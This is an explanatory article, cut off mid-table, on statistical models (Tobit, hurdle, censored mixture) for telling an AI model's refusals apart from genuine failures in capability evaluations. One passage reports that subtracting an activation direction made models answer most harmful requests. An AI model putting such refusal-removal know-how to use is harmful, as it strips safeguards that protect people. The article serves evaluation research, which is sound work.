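# Separating refusals from low scores in AI capability evaluations with hurdle and censored mixture models

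## What a zero can mean in an AI evaluation

A capability evaluation is meant to show what an AI model can do, such as solving a physics problem or finding a security hole in software. Buyers use the results to choose between products, and developers and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers, written by evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. It treats capability and propensity evaluations as separate kinds of test and deals almost entirely with capability.

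A refusal is a response in which the model, or a safety filter around it, declines a task on policy grounds. Scoring software commonly gives a refusal the same zero as a failed attempt, so the average score mixes what the model can do with how often tasks are refused. Hurdle models and censored mixture models are regressions for data with many observations at the lowest value. They can be used to estimate how often an AI model declines and how well it does otherwise. Whether these regressions suit a given evaluation depends on where its zeros came from.

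### From task scores to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. On a pass/fail task the score is 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks passed. Cybench, for example, is a set of 39 pass/fail security puzzles. The model must break into a sealed-off practice system and submit a hidden string of text, and it passes only if the string matches.

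Other tasks give partial credit. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench and on BOTS v1, a defensive exercise in which the model investigates a recorded cyberattack by answering 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the model receives a hint. If it then answers correctly, it earns the question's points minus the points deducted for hints, and if its answer is still wrong at the end, it earns zero. Scores like these show whether the model scored above zero and by how much, while a pass/fail score shows only the first.

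Models also give different answers to the same question on different tries, so evaluators often run each task several times and combine the results. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, lists the usual ways to combine them. The default is the mean, but an evaluator can instead use the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) or the probability that all *k* succeed. The choice changes how much a refusal lowers the score. If a model refuses a task once in three attempts and solves it the other two times, its mean is 0.67, its pass@3 is 1, and its score is 0 if all three attempts must succeed.

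### Where the zeros come from

Some refusals come from the model itself, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. These refusals arrive as ordinary text, usually an apology or a statement of policy. Others come from a filter outside the model. Anthropic's Claude 5 models, for example, run with safety classifiers that can decline a request. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes the result as a normal response with a refusal code and, in most cases, a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". A program can easily count these codes, but it has to guess from the wording whether ordinary text is a refusal.

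A zero labeled as a refusal may be an honest failure. Kassianik and colleagues flagged a response as a refusal if it made no tool call and matched a list of apology, inability or policy phrases, or if the provider reported a content filter. A model's honest admission that it was unable to find the hidden string could match the same list. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved about 110 of 117 attempts, and all seven of its failures were labeled refusals. The published counts do not show whether those were policy refusals or admissions of failure.

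Such an admission is close to abstention, where the model declines to answer because it is unsure or because the question cannot be answered. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, counts both "I don't know" and replies that point out a problem with the question as abstentions. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by ability: a model may refuse a harmful request that it could carry out, but it abstains because it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. An abstention therefore gives some evidence about what the model knows, and a refusal gives much less, if any.

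Refusal and abstention are connected inside the model. Lim and colleagues compared the internal activations of three models on answerable and unanswerable questions and extracted the component shared by three kinds of unanswerable question. Adding that component during generation made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of test questions that they had previously answered. When it was subtracted, the models answered 72% to 100% of harmful requests. Removing the part of the component that overlapped with a separately measured refusal direction weakened this side effect in two of the three models and eliminated it in none. These results give a reason to doubt that refusals and abstentions occur independently of each other. They do not prove that a prompt urging a model to guess more would also make it refuse less, because the experiment edited activations directly.

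Some zeros have little to do with either willingness or knowledge. A *non-answer* is any outcome without a gradable attempt, which includes unreadable output, timeouts and technical errors as well as refusals and abstentions. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026), a re-examination of a financial benchmark, reports an extreme case. A DeepSeek model gave 200 responses on a credit-risk task, none of which named one of the permitted choices, so the scores they received do not measure skill at judging credit. One scoring rule gives the model 0.0000. The rule that ships with the task gives the same responses 0.6600, because it fills in "good", the most common correct answer, whenever it cannot find a choice.

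When a run hits a limit on time, text or money, Inspect scores whatever the model has produced by then, "nearly always as 'incorrect'" according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Kassianik and colleagues counted six attempts by the model MiniMax M3 as failures even though the connection to the provider had broken down. They defend this as measuring the whole deployed system, which is reasonable as long as the result isn't read as a measure of the model alone.

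The remaining case is the genuine zero, where the model makes a real attempt, fails, and scores at the floor. A zero that looks genuine may still be a scoring error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) warns that automatic scorers can fail to match correct responses to the expected answer. When this happens, the benchmark partly ranks models by how well they follow a format.

Genuine zeros also lump together very different levels of ability. A model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack and a model that cannot begin both get 0 on a pass/fail task. In a floor effect, many scores pile up at the lowest possible value, and the data no longer show differences among the models or tasks below it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 47 models scored zero on all 52 items in one set, so those items could not rank them. Scores can also hide progress over time. *Your Benchmark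 Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model can improve substantially while its score barely moves if the benchmark has few questions at the difficulty where the improvement happened.

Refusals make a floor effect harder to interpret. A zero from a genuine attempt means the model's ability on that task is below the level needed to score, but when the model refuses, its ability could be far below that level or well above it.

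### How Inspect records a refusal

By default, Inspect treats a refusal like any other model output. The agent (the program that lets the model work in steps and use tools) either retries or stops, and the task goes on to scoring, "typically scoring zero, which is indistinguishable from a genuine failure", in UK AISI's words. Some scorers record more detail. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* provides one label for a wrong or unusable answer (INCORRECT) and another for nothing to grade (NOANSWER), but both become 0.0 in the average.

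| What happened | What Inspect does by default | Counts in the average? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Scores 0 | Yes |
| Refusal | Typically scores 0; some scorers add a label | Yes |
| Answer in an unreadable format | Scores 0 with the built-in pattern scorers | Yes |
| Time, token or cost limit reached | Scores the unfinished work, nearly always 0 | Yes |
| Technical error | Records an error and stops the run | No |
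| Grading model gives an unreadable verdict | Leaves the task unscored | No |

A scorer can also attach a reason to each score, and "refusal" is one of the standard reasons. This serves as a refusal flag, a label recorded separately from the score that marks whether the model refused the task. If a model refuses one attempt at a task and fails another, combining the attempts can discard the reasons because they differ, and averaging turns the NOANSWER label into 0.0. The logs of the individual attempts keep the original reasons, so an analyst who wants to model refusals should start from those logs rather than from the summary table.

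Evaluators who want to know about refusals immediately can turn on Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option, which raises an error when a response ends with the content-filter code. The error message names the model and the policy area. Because the option checks only for this code, a refusal written as ordinary prose can still be scored. If the evaluator has allowed retries, the error comes only after the model has used all of them on a single step. When set for a whole evaluation, the option also applies to the grading model unless the grader has its own setting, so the error may come from the grader rather than the model being tested.

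The more important side effect of treating refusals as errors is on the average. By default, the first error halts the whole evaluation, so anyone using this option on a model that refuses often will also set Inspect to continue after errors. But UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that Inspect does not score tasks that fail with an error, so the reported accuracy is an average over only the remaining tasks. Another option, `score_on_error`, scores the unfinished work and puts those tasks back into the average, generally as zeros. Two evaluators could get the same responses from the same model on the same benchmark and publish quite different accuracies because they used different settings.

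Inspect can also automatically pass a refused request to another, usually weaker, model, which is called a fallback. The resulting score measures the two models together. Inspect logs which model answered, but after a fallback the provider does not report the policy area of the original refusal.

### Two models that both score 0.42

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pass/fail tasks. Model A refuses 40 and solves 42 of the other 60, a success rate of 0.70 on the tasks it attempts. Model B refuses none and solves 42 of 100. If refusals are scored as zero, both models have 42 ones and 58 zeros, for an average of 0.42. The scores alone don't show that 40 of A's zeros are refusals and 18 are failed attempts, while all 58 of B's are failed attempts.

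An evaluator might want any of three numbers: the share of tasks the model refuses (*r*), its average score on the tasks it attempts (*s*), and the average score it would have had on the refused tasks if it had attempted them (*q*).

- The as-deployed score counts every refusal as zero: (1 − *r*) × *s*. For A this is 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42.
- The answered-only score is *s*, the average over the tasks the model attempted. For A this is 0.70.
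- The no-refusal score is the average the model would have had if it had attempted every task: (1 − *r*) × *s* + *r* × *q*. For A this is 0.42 + 0.4*q*, and the evaluation never observed *q*.

For model B, all three equal 0.42. Model A's no-refusal score is 0.70 if the refused tasks were no harder for it than the rest, and 0.50 if it would have solved only a fifth of the refused tasks.

A company choosing an assistant mostly needs the as-deployed score, on which A and B are tied, because refused work does not get done. A confident wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal, so the refusal rate is useful too. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses the as-deployed convention in persuasion tests, scoring a refused attempt as having no persuasive effect, and then repeats the analysis without refusals to describe how persuasive the models are when they comply.

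Leaving refusals out gives the answered-only score, which suits comparisons of how well models do on the tasks they attempt. But A chose which 60 tasks to attempt. If B solved 40 of those 60 and only 2 of the 40 that A refused, then B's rate on the shared tasks is 0.67, and A's large lead almost disappears. A fair comparison uses the tasks that both models attempted.

Judging dangerous capability requires the score a model would get if it did not refuse. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, and a determined actor may find a way around refusals. Developers try to measure this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers must build such a version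 if they don't already have one. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused to run a harmful influence campaign. That refusal alone would have left its ability unknown, but the helpful-only version tried and fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need.

OpenAI has used a cruder method, counting refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound. Model A would get 0.82. This is cautious, but it makes a model that refuses more look more dangerous. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's explanation of the method, suggests that the few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's biology results came from this adjustment.

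The as-deployed, answered-only and no-refusal scores can differ widely. In the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, the version of a model that Anthropic released with extra safeguards, refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 of 117 attempts, and the other 106 all counted as refusals. Its as-deployed score was therefore 9.4% and its answered-only score 100%, but the second figure is inflated because only failed attempts could be labelled refusals. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. That is probably a better guide to its no-refusal score than either earlier number, but the comparison is not controlled, since the date and the provider's systems may have changed along with the account. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had refused only 10 attempts in the earlier run, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% between the same two periods.

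## Four regression models for scores that pile up at zero

Tobit, hurdle, zero-inflated and censored mixture models all describe a score *y* that has a floor, here 0, and often equals it. They differ in how they explain zeros. A Tobit model treats every zero as a very low score. A hurdle model uses a separate equation for zeros, and the zero-inflated and censored mixture models allow zeros to come from two sources. As before, *r* is the probability that an AI model refuses a task.

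### Tobit: a zero is a value below the floor

The economist James Tobin published the oldest of the four in 1958. He was studying household spending on durable goods, and, as Amemiya explains in *Tobit Models*, his regression took account of the fact that spending cannot be negative. Applied to test scores, the idea is that each task has a hidden value *v*, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The recorded score is

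*y* = max(0, *v*).

If *v* is 0.4, the score is 0.4, but if *v* is −0.1 or −2, the score is 0. In a regression, μ depends on predictors such as the task's topic or the time a human expert would need for it.

The probability of a zero is the share of the bell curve that lies at or below the floor. Because (*v* − μ)/σ has a standard normal distribution, with cumulative probability Φ,

P(*y* = 0) = P(*v* ≤ 0) = Φ(−μ/σ).

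A positive score equals its hidden value, so its density is the normal density (1/σ) φ((*y* − μ)/σ), where φ is the standard normal density. The likelihood is the product of these terms over all tasks, and the estimates are the values of μ and σ that maximize it.

Tobit regression is sensible for genuine zeros because it allows hidden values below the floor, which can differ with ability even when the observed scores are all zero. It doesn't suit refusals, because it treats a zero from refusing an easy task as evidence that the AI model has very low ability on that task.

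Tobit also uses the same μ to set both how often scores exceed zero and how large the positive scores are. Wooldridge (2009) explains in the lecture slides *Hurdle and "Selection" Models* that any predictor must therefore push the chance of a positive score and the size of positive scores in the same direction. If one predictor has twice the effect of another on the chance, it must also have twice the effect on the size. Tobit therefore can't represent an AI model that refuses most malware tasks but does very well on those it attempts. It will make malware tasks look hard, understate the model's success on the ones it attempted, or do some of both.

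### Hurdle: zeros get their own equation

John Cragg loosened this restriction in 1971. In his hurdle model, a score clears the hurdle (exceeds zero) with probability *h*, so

P(*y* = 0) = 1 − *h*.

A second equation covers the size of the scores that clear it. One of Cragg's choices was a normal distribution cut off at zero, with density

*f*(*y* | *y* > 0) = (1/σ) φ((*y* − μ)/σ) / Φ(μ/σ).

Dividing by Φ(μ/σ), the share of the bell curve above zero, makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. A zero can come only from the first equation, so it represents a failure to clear the hurdle and has no hidden value in the regression.

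Each zero contributes log(1 − *h*) to the log-likelihood, and each positive score contributes log *h* + log *f*(*y* | *y* > 0). Collecting the terms gives

log *L* = [Σ over zeros of log(1 − *h*) + Σ over positives of log *h*] + [Σ over positives of log *f*(*y* | *y* > 0)].

Because the first bracket contains only *h* and the second only μ and σ, an analyst can fit a yes/no regression to all the scores and a separate regression to the positive ones. Wooldridge does this for hours worked, using data on 753 married women, 428 of whom had paid work. The log-likelihoods are −401.30 for the yes/no part and −3,390.65 for the hours part, which add up to −3,791.95 for the whole hurdle model. More education clearly raised the chance that a woman worked. Among women who worked, its estimated effect on hours was slightly negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A Tobit model must give both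 effects the same sign.

*Fitting and interpreting Cragg's tobit alternative using Stata* (Burke, 2009) shows that Cragg's model reduces to tobit when both equations use the same predictors and the coefficients in the first equal those in the second divided by σ. An analyst can therefore test whether the extra flexibility is needed. Burke also warns that the two parts need to be interpreted together, even when they are fitted separately. The average score is *h* times the average of the positive scores, so a predictor that raises *h* and lowers the positive scores, or the reverse, can move the overall average either way.

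The split rests on the assumption that, after accounting for the predictors, clearing the hurdle is unrelated to how large the score would be. For refusals, this means the AI model does not selectively decline the tasks it would do worst or best on.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) uses a hurdle model to study gaps in how AI search tools credit their sources. Most answers had a gap of exactly zero, so the first equation models whether there is a gap and the second models its size. Zero is a natural place for the hurdle because every zero in that study means a fully attributed answer, whereas zeros in capability evaluations rarely have a single meaning.

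### Mixtures: zeros from two sources

*Working with tricky outcomes with lots of zeros* explains zero inflation with an example from Richard McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking* about monks who copy manuscripts. On some days the monks drink and copy nothing. On other days they work but may still finish nothing because they are slow or the text is difficult, so a day with zero manuscripts could be either kind.

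Lambert (1992), in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, worked out the regression for such counts. The data came from a soldering experiment at AT&T Bell Laboratories, which recorded defects in 675 small areas of circuit boards. Of these areas, 81% had no defects, but even the richest standard count model predicted only 71%. The standard model also predicted too few areas with nine or more defects. Lambert's explanation was that the process moves between a "perfect" state, in which defects are almost impossible, and an imperfect state in which they follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. If the zero-only state has probability *r* and the average count in the other state is λ, then

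P(*y* = 0) = *r* + (1 − *r*) e^(−λ),

P(*y* = *k*) = (1 − *r*) e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*! for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

In an evaluation, *y* might be the number of security holes an AI model finds in a program. The term *r* would cover refusals, and e^(−λ) is the chance that a real search finds nothing. When the count has a maximum, such as the steps completed in a ten-step attack, a binomial distribution fits better than a Poisson. *Zero‐inflated Poisson and binomial regression with random effects* (Hall, 2000) adapted Lambert's method to capped counts.

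A censored mixture applies the same idea to Tobit. With probability *r*, a separate process produces a zero. Otherwise the score follows a Tobit model and can still be zero if the hidden value lies below the floor:

P(*y* = 0) = *r* + (1 − *r*) Φ(−μ/σ).

Positive scores have density (1 − *r*)(1/σ) φ((*y* − μ)/σ). Setting *r* to 0 gives the Tobit model. *A new mixture-based fixed-effect model* (Desousa, Saulo and colleagues, 2018) traces a model of this form to a 1995 analysis of measles vaccination in Haiti. Of 330 children, 86 had antibody levels too low for the test to measure. In the model, such a reading can come either from a separate group or from the bottom of the same distribution as the measurable readings.

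Economists developed the censored mixture earlier. In *Statistical Models for Zero Expenditures in Household Budgets*, Deaton and Irish (1984) added to Tobit a random process that replaces some spending records with zeros, for instance because a household misreported. They describe the result as essentially Cragg's "double-hurdle" model. Burke uses the same name for the hurdle model above, where zeros have only one source, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which likelihood an analyst fitted.

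Nobody labels the zeros in these data, so the estimate of *r* has to come from the shape of the positive scores. They trace out the upper part of a bell curve, which implies how much of the curve lies below zero. Any zeros beyond that amount go to the separate process. Since P(*y* > 0) = (1 − *r*) Φ(μ/σ),

*r* = 1 − P(*y* > 0) / Φ(μ/σ).

If the curve isn't normal, the estimate of *r* will generally be wrong, however many tasks there are. Deaton and Irish had a related problem with the budgets of 6,837 British households. They expected more zeros than Tobit predicted. However, they found no sign of a second source of zeros for tobacco, and alcohol and durable goods had fewer zeros than Tobit predicted. A censored mixture can only add zeros to Tobit, so it could not explain the shortage, whereas a hurdle model can fit either a shortage or a surplus. Dropping the assumption of normality hardly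 changed the result, and the paper ends without a convincing explanation.

In the measles data, Desousa and colleagues found that Tobit models with symmetric distributions fitted badly, while one with a skewed distribution seemed adequate apart from some problems in the tails. They still preferred to add a separate source of zeros. *Bayesian Inference for Skew-Normal Mixture Models With Left-Censoring* also combines such a source with a skewed distribution for the hidden values. Test scores can be just as skewed, so an analyst should at least check whether the estimated refusal rate changes much under a different distribution.

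Even a correct estimate of *r* wouldn't identify the process behind it. Deaton and Irish show that misreporting and infrequent shopping lead to the same likelihood when *r* is constant. A household that records no coffee in a two-week survey may buy it only once a month or may have forgotten to write the purchase down, and the data cannot show which. In an evaluation, *r* would include timeouts, lost connections and unreadable answers as well as refusals.

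*Introduction to mhurdle*, the guide to a statistics package, allows three sources of zeros in household spending: people who would never buy a product (such as vegetarians and meat), people who would buy it at a different income or price, and people who happened not to shop during the survey. A refusal resembles the first source, and a genuine zero resembles the second. The third has no good counterpart in testing, because the equation for infrequent shoppers assumes that they make up for missed trips by buying more at a time, whereas an AI model that times out on one task does not score extra on the next.

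Analysts can fit censored mixtures in Mplus as "censored-inflated" regressions (Mplus, 2022). In the Mplus demonstration with 500 simulated observations, the standard errors are 0.21 to 0.28 for the coefficients of the zero process and 0.09 to 0.12 for those of the hidden score. Stata's *fmm* command fits a different model, a mixture of two or more Tobit regressions. Each group in that mixture has its own hidden values and can produce positive scores, so by default no group represents refusals.

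### Put the hurdle on the refusal flag

A standard hurdle model puts the hurdle at the lowest possible score. In Stata's *churdle* command, for example, the first equation determines which observations fall on the boundary. With test scores, that puts refusals and genuine zeros in the same category. Model A from the earlier example refused 40 tasks, failed 18 and solved 42. A hurdle at zero would estimate *h* as 0.42, the same as for model B, which refused nothing. The first part of the model would therefore not measure willingness to attempt a task, though the output might label it "participation".

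The hurdle should instead separate refused tasks from attempted ones, using the refusal flag. Wooldridge's slides give a reason, although they are about economics. If a family gives nothing to charity, zero is the real amount, so there is no unobserved donation to ask about. But it makes sense to ask what a student would have scored at a different school. A refused task is like the second case, since the same AI model might have scored well if it had tried. The zero recorded for a refusal therefore stands in for a score nobody observed, unlike a zero earned on an attempted task.

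With the flag, each task falls into one of three branches:

| Outcome | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Refused | *r* |
| Attempted, score of zero | (1 − *r*) Φ(−μ/σ) |
| Attempted, score above zero | (1 − *r*)(1/σ) φ((*y* − μ)/σ) |

Adding the first two rows gives the censored mixture's probability of a zero, so the flag supplies exactly the information that the mixture has to infer from the shape of the scores. The log-likelihood again splits into two parts:

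log *L* = [Σ over refused tasks of log *r* + Σ over attempted tasks of log(1 − *r*)] + [Tobit log-likelihood of the attempted tasks].

In practice, this means fitting a yes/no regression for the flag using all tasks, and a Tobit regression for the scores using only the attempted ones. Lambert similarly notes, for soldering defects, that if the source of every zero were known, each part of the model could be fitted separately and easily. Deaton and Irish also note that their likelihood simplifies in that case.

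If the chance of a genuine zero and the size of positive scores depend on different predictors, an analyst can replace the Tobit model in the second part with a hurdle model at zero, fitted only to attempted tasks. The full model then has two hurdles in sequence, attempting the task and scoring above zero.

Some logs have refusal flags for only part of the data, perhaps because a provider began returning refusal codes halfway through. Labeled outcomes can use the three branches, and each unlabeled zero can use the sum of the first two. This works if whether a zero is labeled doesn't depend on what caused it. It would fail if the labels came from a filter that catches cyber refusals but misses refusals written as ordinary text. Timeouts and technical errors need their own flags, or they will be counted as genuine zeros.

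### A worked example with partial credit

Suppose an AI model refuses 30% of tasks (*r* = 0.3), and its hidden values on all tasks have mean μ = 0.2 and standard deviation σ = 0.3. Then μ/σ is 0.67, and 25.2% of attempts score zero. The overall share of zeros is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.252 = 0.477.

Out of 1,000 tasks, the AI model refuses 300, attempts but scores zero on about 177, and scores above zero on about 523. Refusals make up 63% of the zeros. The average score is 0.245 on attempted tasks and 0.172 across all tasks if refusals count as zero.

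A Tobit model that treats all 477 zeros as low scores has to put 47.7% of its bell curve below the floor. This requires a μ/σ of about 0.06, when the true value is 0.67. A full Tobit fit must match the positive scores as well as the zeros, and it compromises at a ratio of about 0.08. With a very large sample, the different regressions would settle at these values:

| Regression | Probability of the separate zero process | μ | σ |
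|---|---|---|---|
| Tobit on all scores | None | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Hurdle at zero | 0.477 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Censored mixture, no flag | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Three branches, with flag | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The hurdle at zero recovers μ and σ. Treating its 47.7% zero rate as the refusal rate would overstate refusals by more than half, because the zero rate includes attempts that scored zero. The average positive score, 0.328, leaves out those attempts, so using it as the average score on attempted tasks would overstate performance by about a third.

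The censored mixture does as well as the flag here only because the example and the regression both use a normal distribution. It also can only estimate the probability that each zero was a refusal, which is 63% for a typical task. If tasks differ in difficulty but have the same refusal rate, that probability is 99% for an easy task (μ = 0.8), where genuine zeros are very rare, and 32% for a hard one (μ = −0.4). Lambert's fitting method uses this kind of calculation to assign each zero a probability of coming from the separate process, then refits both parts using those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

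### Pass/fail tasks and repeated attempts

Pass/fail scores have no shape above zero, because every positive score is 1. A hurdle model at zero therefore has nothing left to estimate in its second part. Let *p* be the probability that the AI model succeeds on a task it attempts. With one attempt per task and no flag,

P(*y* = 1) = (1 − *r*) *p*.

Without a flag marking refusals, the data identify only the product (1 − *r*)*p*. A pass rate of 0.42 fits *r* = 0 with *p* = 0.42, *r* = 0.4 with *p* = 0.7, and *r* = 0.58 with *p* = 1. More tasks would make the estimate of 0.42 more precise but wouldn't help choose among the three. With a flag, *r* and *p* can be estimated separately, *r* as the share of tasks refused and *p* as the pass rate on the rest.

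Repeated attempts can sometimes stand in for the flag. Suppose the AI model either refuses a task every time or attempts it every time, and that each of *K* attempts at a task it accepts succeeds independently with probability *p*. Then

P(all *K* attempts fail) = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)^*K*.

This is a zero-inflated binomial model, and two attempts are enough to find *r* and *p*. A single attempt succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)*p*, and two attempts both succeed with probability (1 − *r*)*p*². Dividing the second probability by the first gives *p*, and either probability then gives *r*.

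With *K* = 5, *r* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.3, the chance that all five attempts at a task fail is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7^5, or about 0.50. The overall pass rate is 0.18. If there were no refusals and every attempt had an 18% chance of passing, only 37% of tasks would have five failures. The difference between 37% and 50% indicates that something is blocking some of the tasks. So does the average among tasks solved at least once, which is 1.8 successes out of five instead of the 1.4 expected without refusals.

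This result depends heavily on the assumption that refusals are fixed for each task. If the AI model instead has the same independent 40% chance of refusing on every attempt, each attempt has an independent 18% chance of success. The share of tasks with five failures then returns to 37%, and the repeated attempts provide no information about *r*. Many AI models probably fall between these cases, refusing some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

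Differences in difficulty cause a second problem. Suppose the AI model refuses nothing, but its success probability varies from task to task, following a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1) with mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.17. Many tasks are then nearly impossible, and a few are fairly easy. The two situations produce similar results:

| Successes in five attempts | 40% of tasks refused, *p* = 0.3 on the rest | No refusals, varying difficulty |
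|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

An analyst who fitted the refusal formula to the pass rate and the share of tasks where every attempt failed would report a 40% refusal rate for an AI model that never refused. The rest of the distribution would be little help on a benchmark with 39 tasks, like Cybench, because the expected counts in the two columns differ by fewer than two tasks in every row. With thousands of tasks, the analyst could tell the columns apart. But if the AI model cannot solve 40% of the tasks and has a 30% chance on each of the others, the results match the refusal column exactly, and neither more tasks nor more attempts can distinguish inability from refusal.

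*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits mixtures of beta distributions to AI evaluations with few trials. When it examines how scores depend on the prompt, it assumes that all answers under one prompt have the same chance of being correct, which it calls an approximation because questions differ in difficulty. This may be good enough for estimating the average or spread of scores. It is much riskier for estimating refusals, because the variation it leaves out can also produce tasks where every attempt fails, and those are the tasks used to estimate refusals. Searching the logs for refusals, even imperfectly, will usually help more than running extra attempts.

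### Scores between 0 and 1

Partial-credit scores usually have a ceiling as well as a floor, and the normal distribution has neither. In the worked example the ceiling hardly matters, because only about 0.4% of hidden values exceed 1. On an easier benchmark many would, and a Tobit model with two limits could account for this by treating a perfect score as a hidden value at or above 1.

Beta regression is the main alternative. It describes scores strictly between 0 and 1 by their mean *m* and a precision that controls how tightly they cluster around it. A beta distribution gives no probability to exactly 0 or 1, so the regression needs extra components for both. *A Bayesian Additive Regression Trees Model for zero and one inflated data* (2025) describes a model, developed for trials of alcohol treatment, that has one part for zeros, one for ones and one for everything in between.

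For an evaluation with a refusal flag, let *z* be the probability that an attempt scores 0 and *o* the probability that an attempt scores 1 if it doesn't score 0. The average score with refusals counted as zero is then

(1 − *r*)(1 − *z*)[*o* + (1 − *o*)*m*].

With *r* = 0.2, *z* = 0.25, *o* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5, this gives 0.33, and dropping the first factor gives an answered-only score of 0.41.

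Software often calls the version of beta regression with extra zeros "zero-inflated beta". *Working with tricky outcomes with lots of zeros* points out that it is a hurdle model, because the beta part cannot produce zeros. The name could mislead someone analyzing refusals into thinking the model can separate two kinds of zero. Without a flag for refusals, it estimates only the total share of zeros, because a beta distribution does not extend below the floor. A censored mixture can at least attempt the separation without a flag, because its bell curve does extend below the floor.

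The order of the steps matters too. The alcohol-trial paper notes that brms, a widely used statistics package, orders them differently. In brms, the combined zero-and-one model first estimates whether a score is at either extreme, then which extreme. If refusals are recorded as zeros, the first step groups them with perfect scores, so its estimate would rise whether an AI model refused more often or got more perfect scores. Removing refused tasks first, and modeling them with the flag, avoids this.

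Rubric graders often give whole points, such as 0 to 4, which a smooth distribution fits poorly. *Linked-Tucker Factorized Individualized Regression for Paired Multivariate Categorical Outcomes* (2026) models similar data on tooth decay, using a hurdle for whether there is any decay and an ordered-category regression for its severity. That hurdle belongs at zero because zero means a healthy tooth. For rubric scores, the hurdle should again separate refusals from attempts, and a grade of 0 for a real attempt can be the lowest ordered category.

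### Differences among tasks and AI models

So far *r* and μ have been the same for every task, apart from measured predictors. Real tasks also differ in ways nobody has measured. A regression can allow for this by giving each task and each AI model its own terms. For AI model *i* and task *j*,

log[*r*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *r*ᵢⱼ)] = *a*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ,

μᵢⱼ = θᵢ − *b*ⱼ.

Here *a* is the AI model's general tendency to refuse, and *c* is how strongly the task tends to trigger refusals. The model's ability is θ, and the task's difficulty is *b*. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses abilities and difficulties of this kind to analyze benchmark scores, with a separate ability for each AI model on each benchmark.

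The task terms are usually random effects, so the regression treats them as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread. This pulls an extreme estimate based on two or three attempts back toward the average. It also accounts for the tendency of attempts at the same task to get similar scores. Three attempts at each of 39 tasks give less information than single attempts at 117 separate tasks would, and an analysis that ignores this will report margins of error that are too narrow. AI models can also have random effects, but five or six models are too few to estimate a spread well, so giving each its own fixed term is safer.

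Both equations need task effects. The foreign-aid analysis in *Working with tricky outcomes with lots of zeros* gives each country its own level and trend in the equation for the amount of aid, but models the chance of receiving none using only the year. Doing the same in an evaluation would assume that all tasks with the same measured predictors are equally likely to draw a refusal. That assumption is hard to defend when safety filters target particular subjects. The task effects in the two equations may also be correlated, for instance if the tasks that draw refusals are harder than the rest.

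These effects are fairly straightforward to estimate when refusals are flagged. Without flags, random effects for difficulty make pass/fail data more ambiguous, because a task failed on every attempt can be fitted either as a refusal or as a very difficult task. The estimated refusal rate then depends on how many very difficult tasks the assumed distribution of difficulty allows. Switching from a normal distribution to one with more extreme values can lower the estimated rate from the same data.

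## What the data can say about tasks the model refused

With a refusal flag, an evaluator can estimate an AI model's refusal rate *r* and its answered-only score *s*, but not *q*, the average score it would have had on the refused tasks. Subtracting the no-refusal score from the answered-only score gives

*s* − [(1 − *r*)*s* + *rq*] = *r*(*s* − *q*).

The two scores agree only if the AI model refuses nothing or would have done just as well on the refused tasks as on the others. A filter triggered by requests for working attack code may block mostly hard tasks, which makes *q* lower than *s*, while one triggered by alarming words may block many easy questions, which makes *q* higher.

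*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) shows how much error rates can differ between answered and withheld problems. In one experiment, a second model rated each solution, and the system withheld the 30% with the lowest ratings. The error rate fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on the ones it still answered, which implies an error rate of about 41% on the withheld problems. The system abstained on these problems because its answers looked wrong. Policy refusals don't target wrong answers, so they probably produce a smaller gap, but it may not be zero.

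### Missing at random and missing not at random

Scores are *missing at random* if, among tasks with the same recorded features, whether the AI model refuses is unrelated to the score it would have earned. Otherwise, they are *missing not at random*. Despite the name, scores can be missing at random even when refusals follow a strict rule, as long as the rule depends only on features the evaluator recorded.

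Suppose that half of model A's 100 tasks are about cybersecurity:

| Topic | Tasks | Refused | Attempted | Solved | Success rate on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 50 | 35 | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
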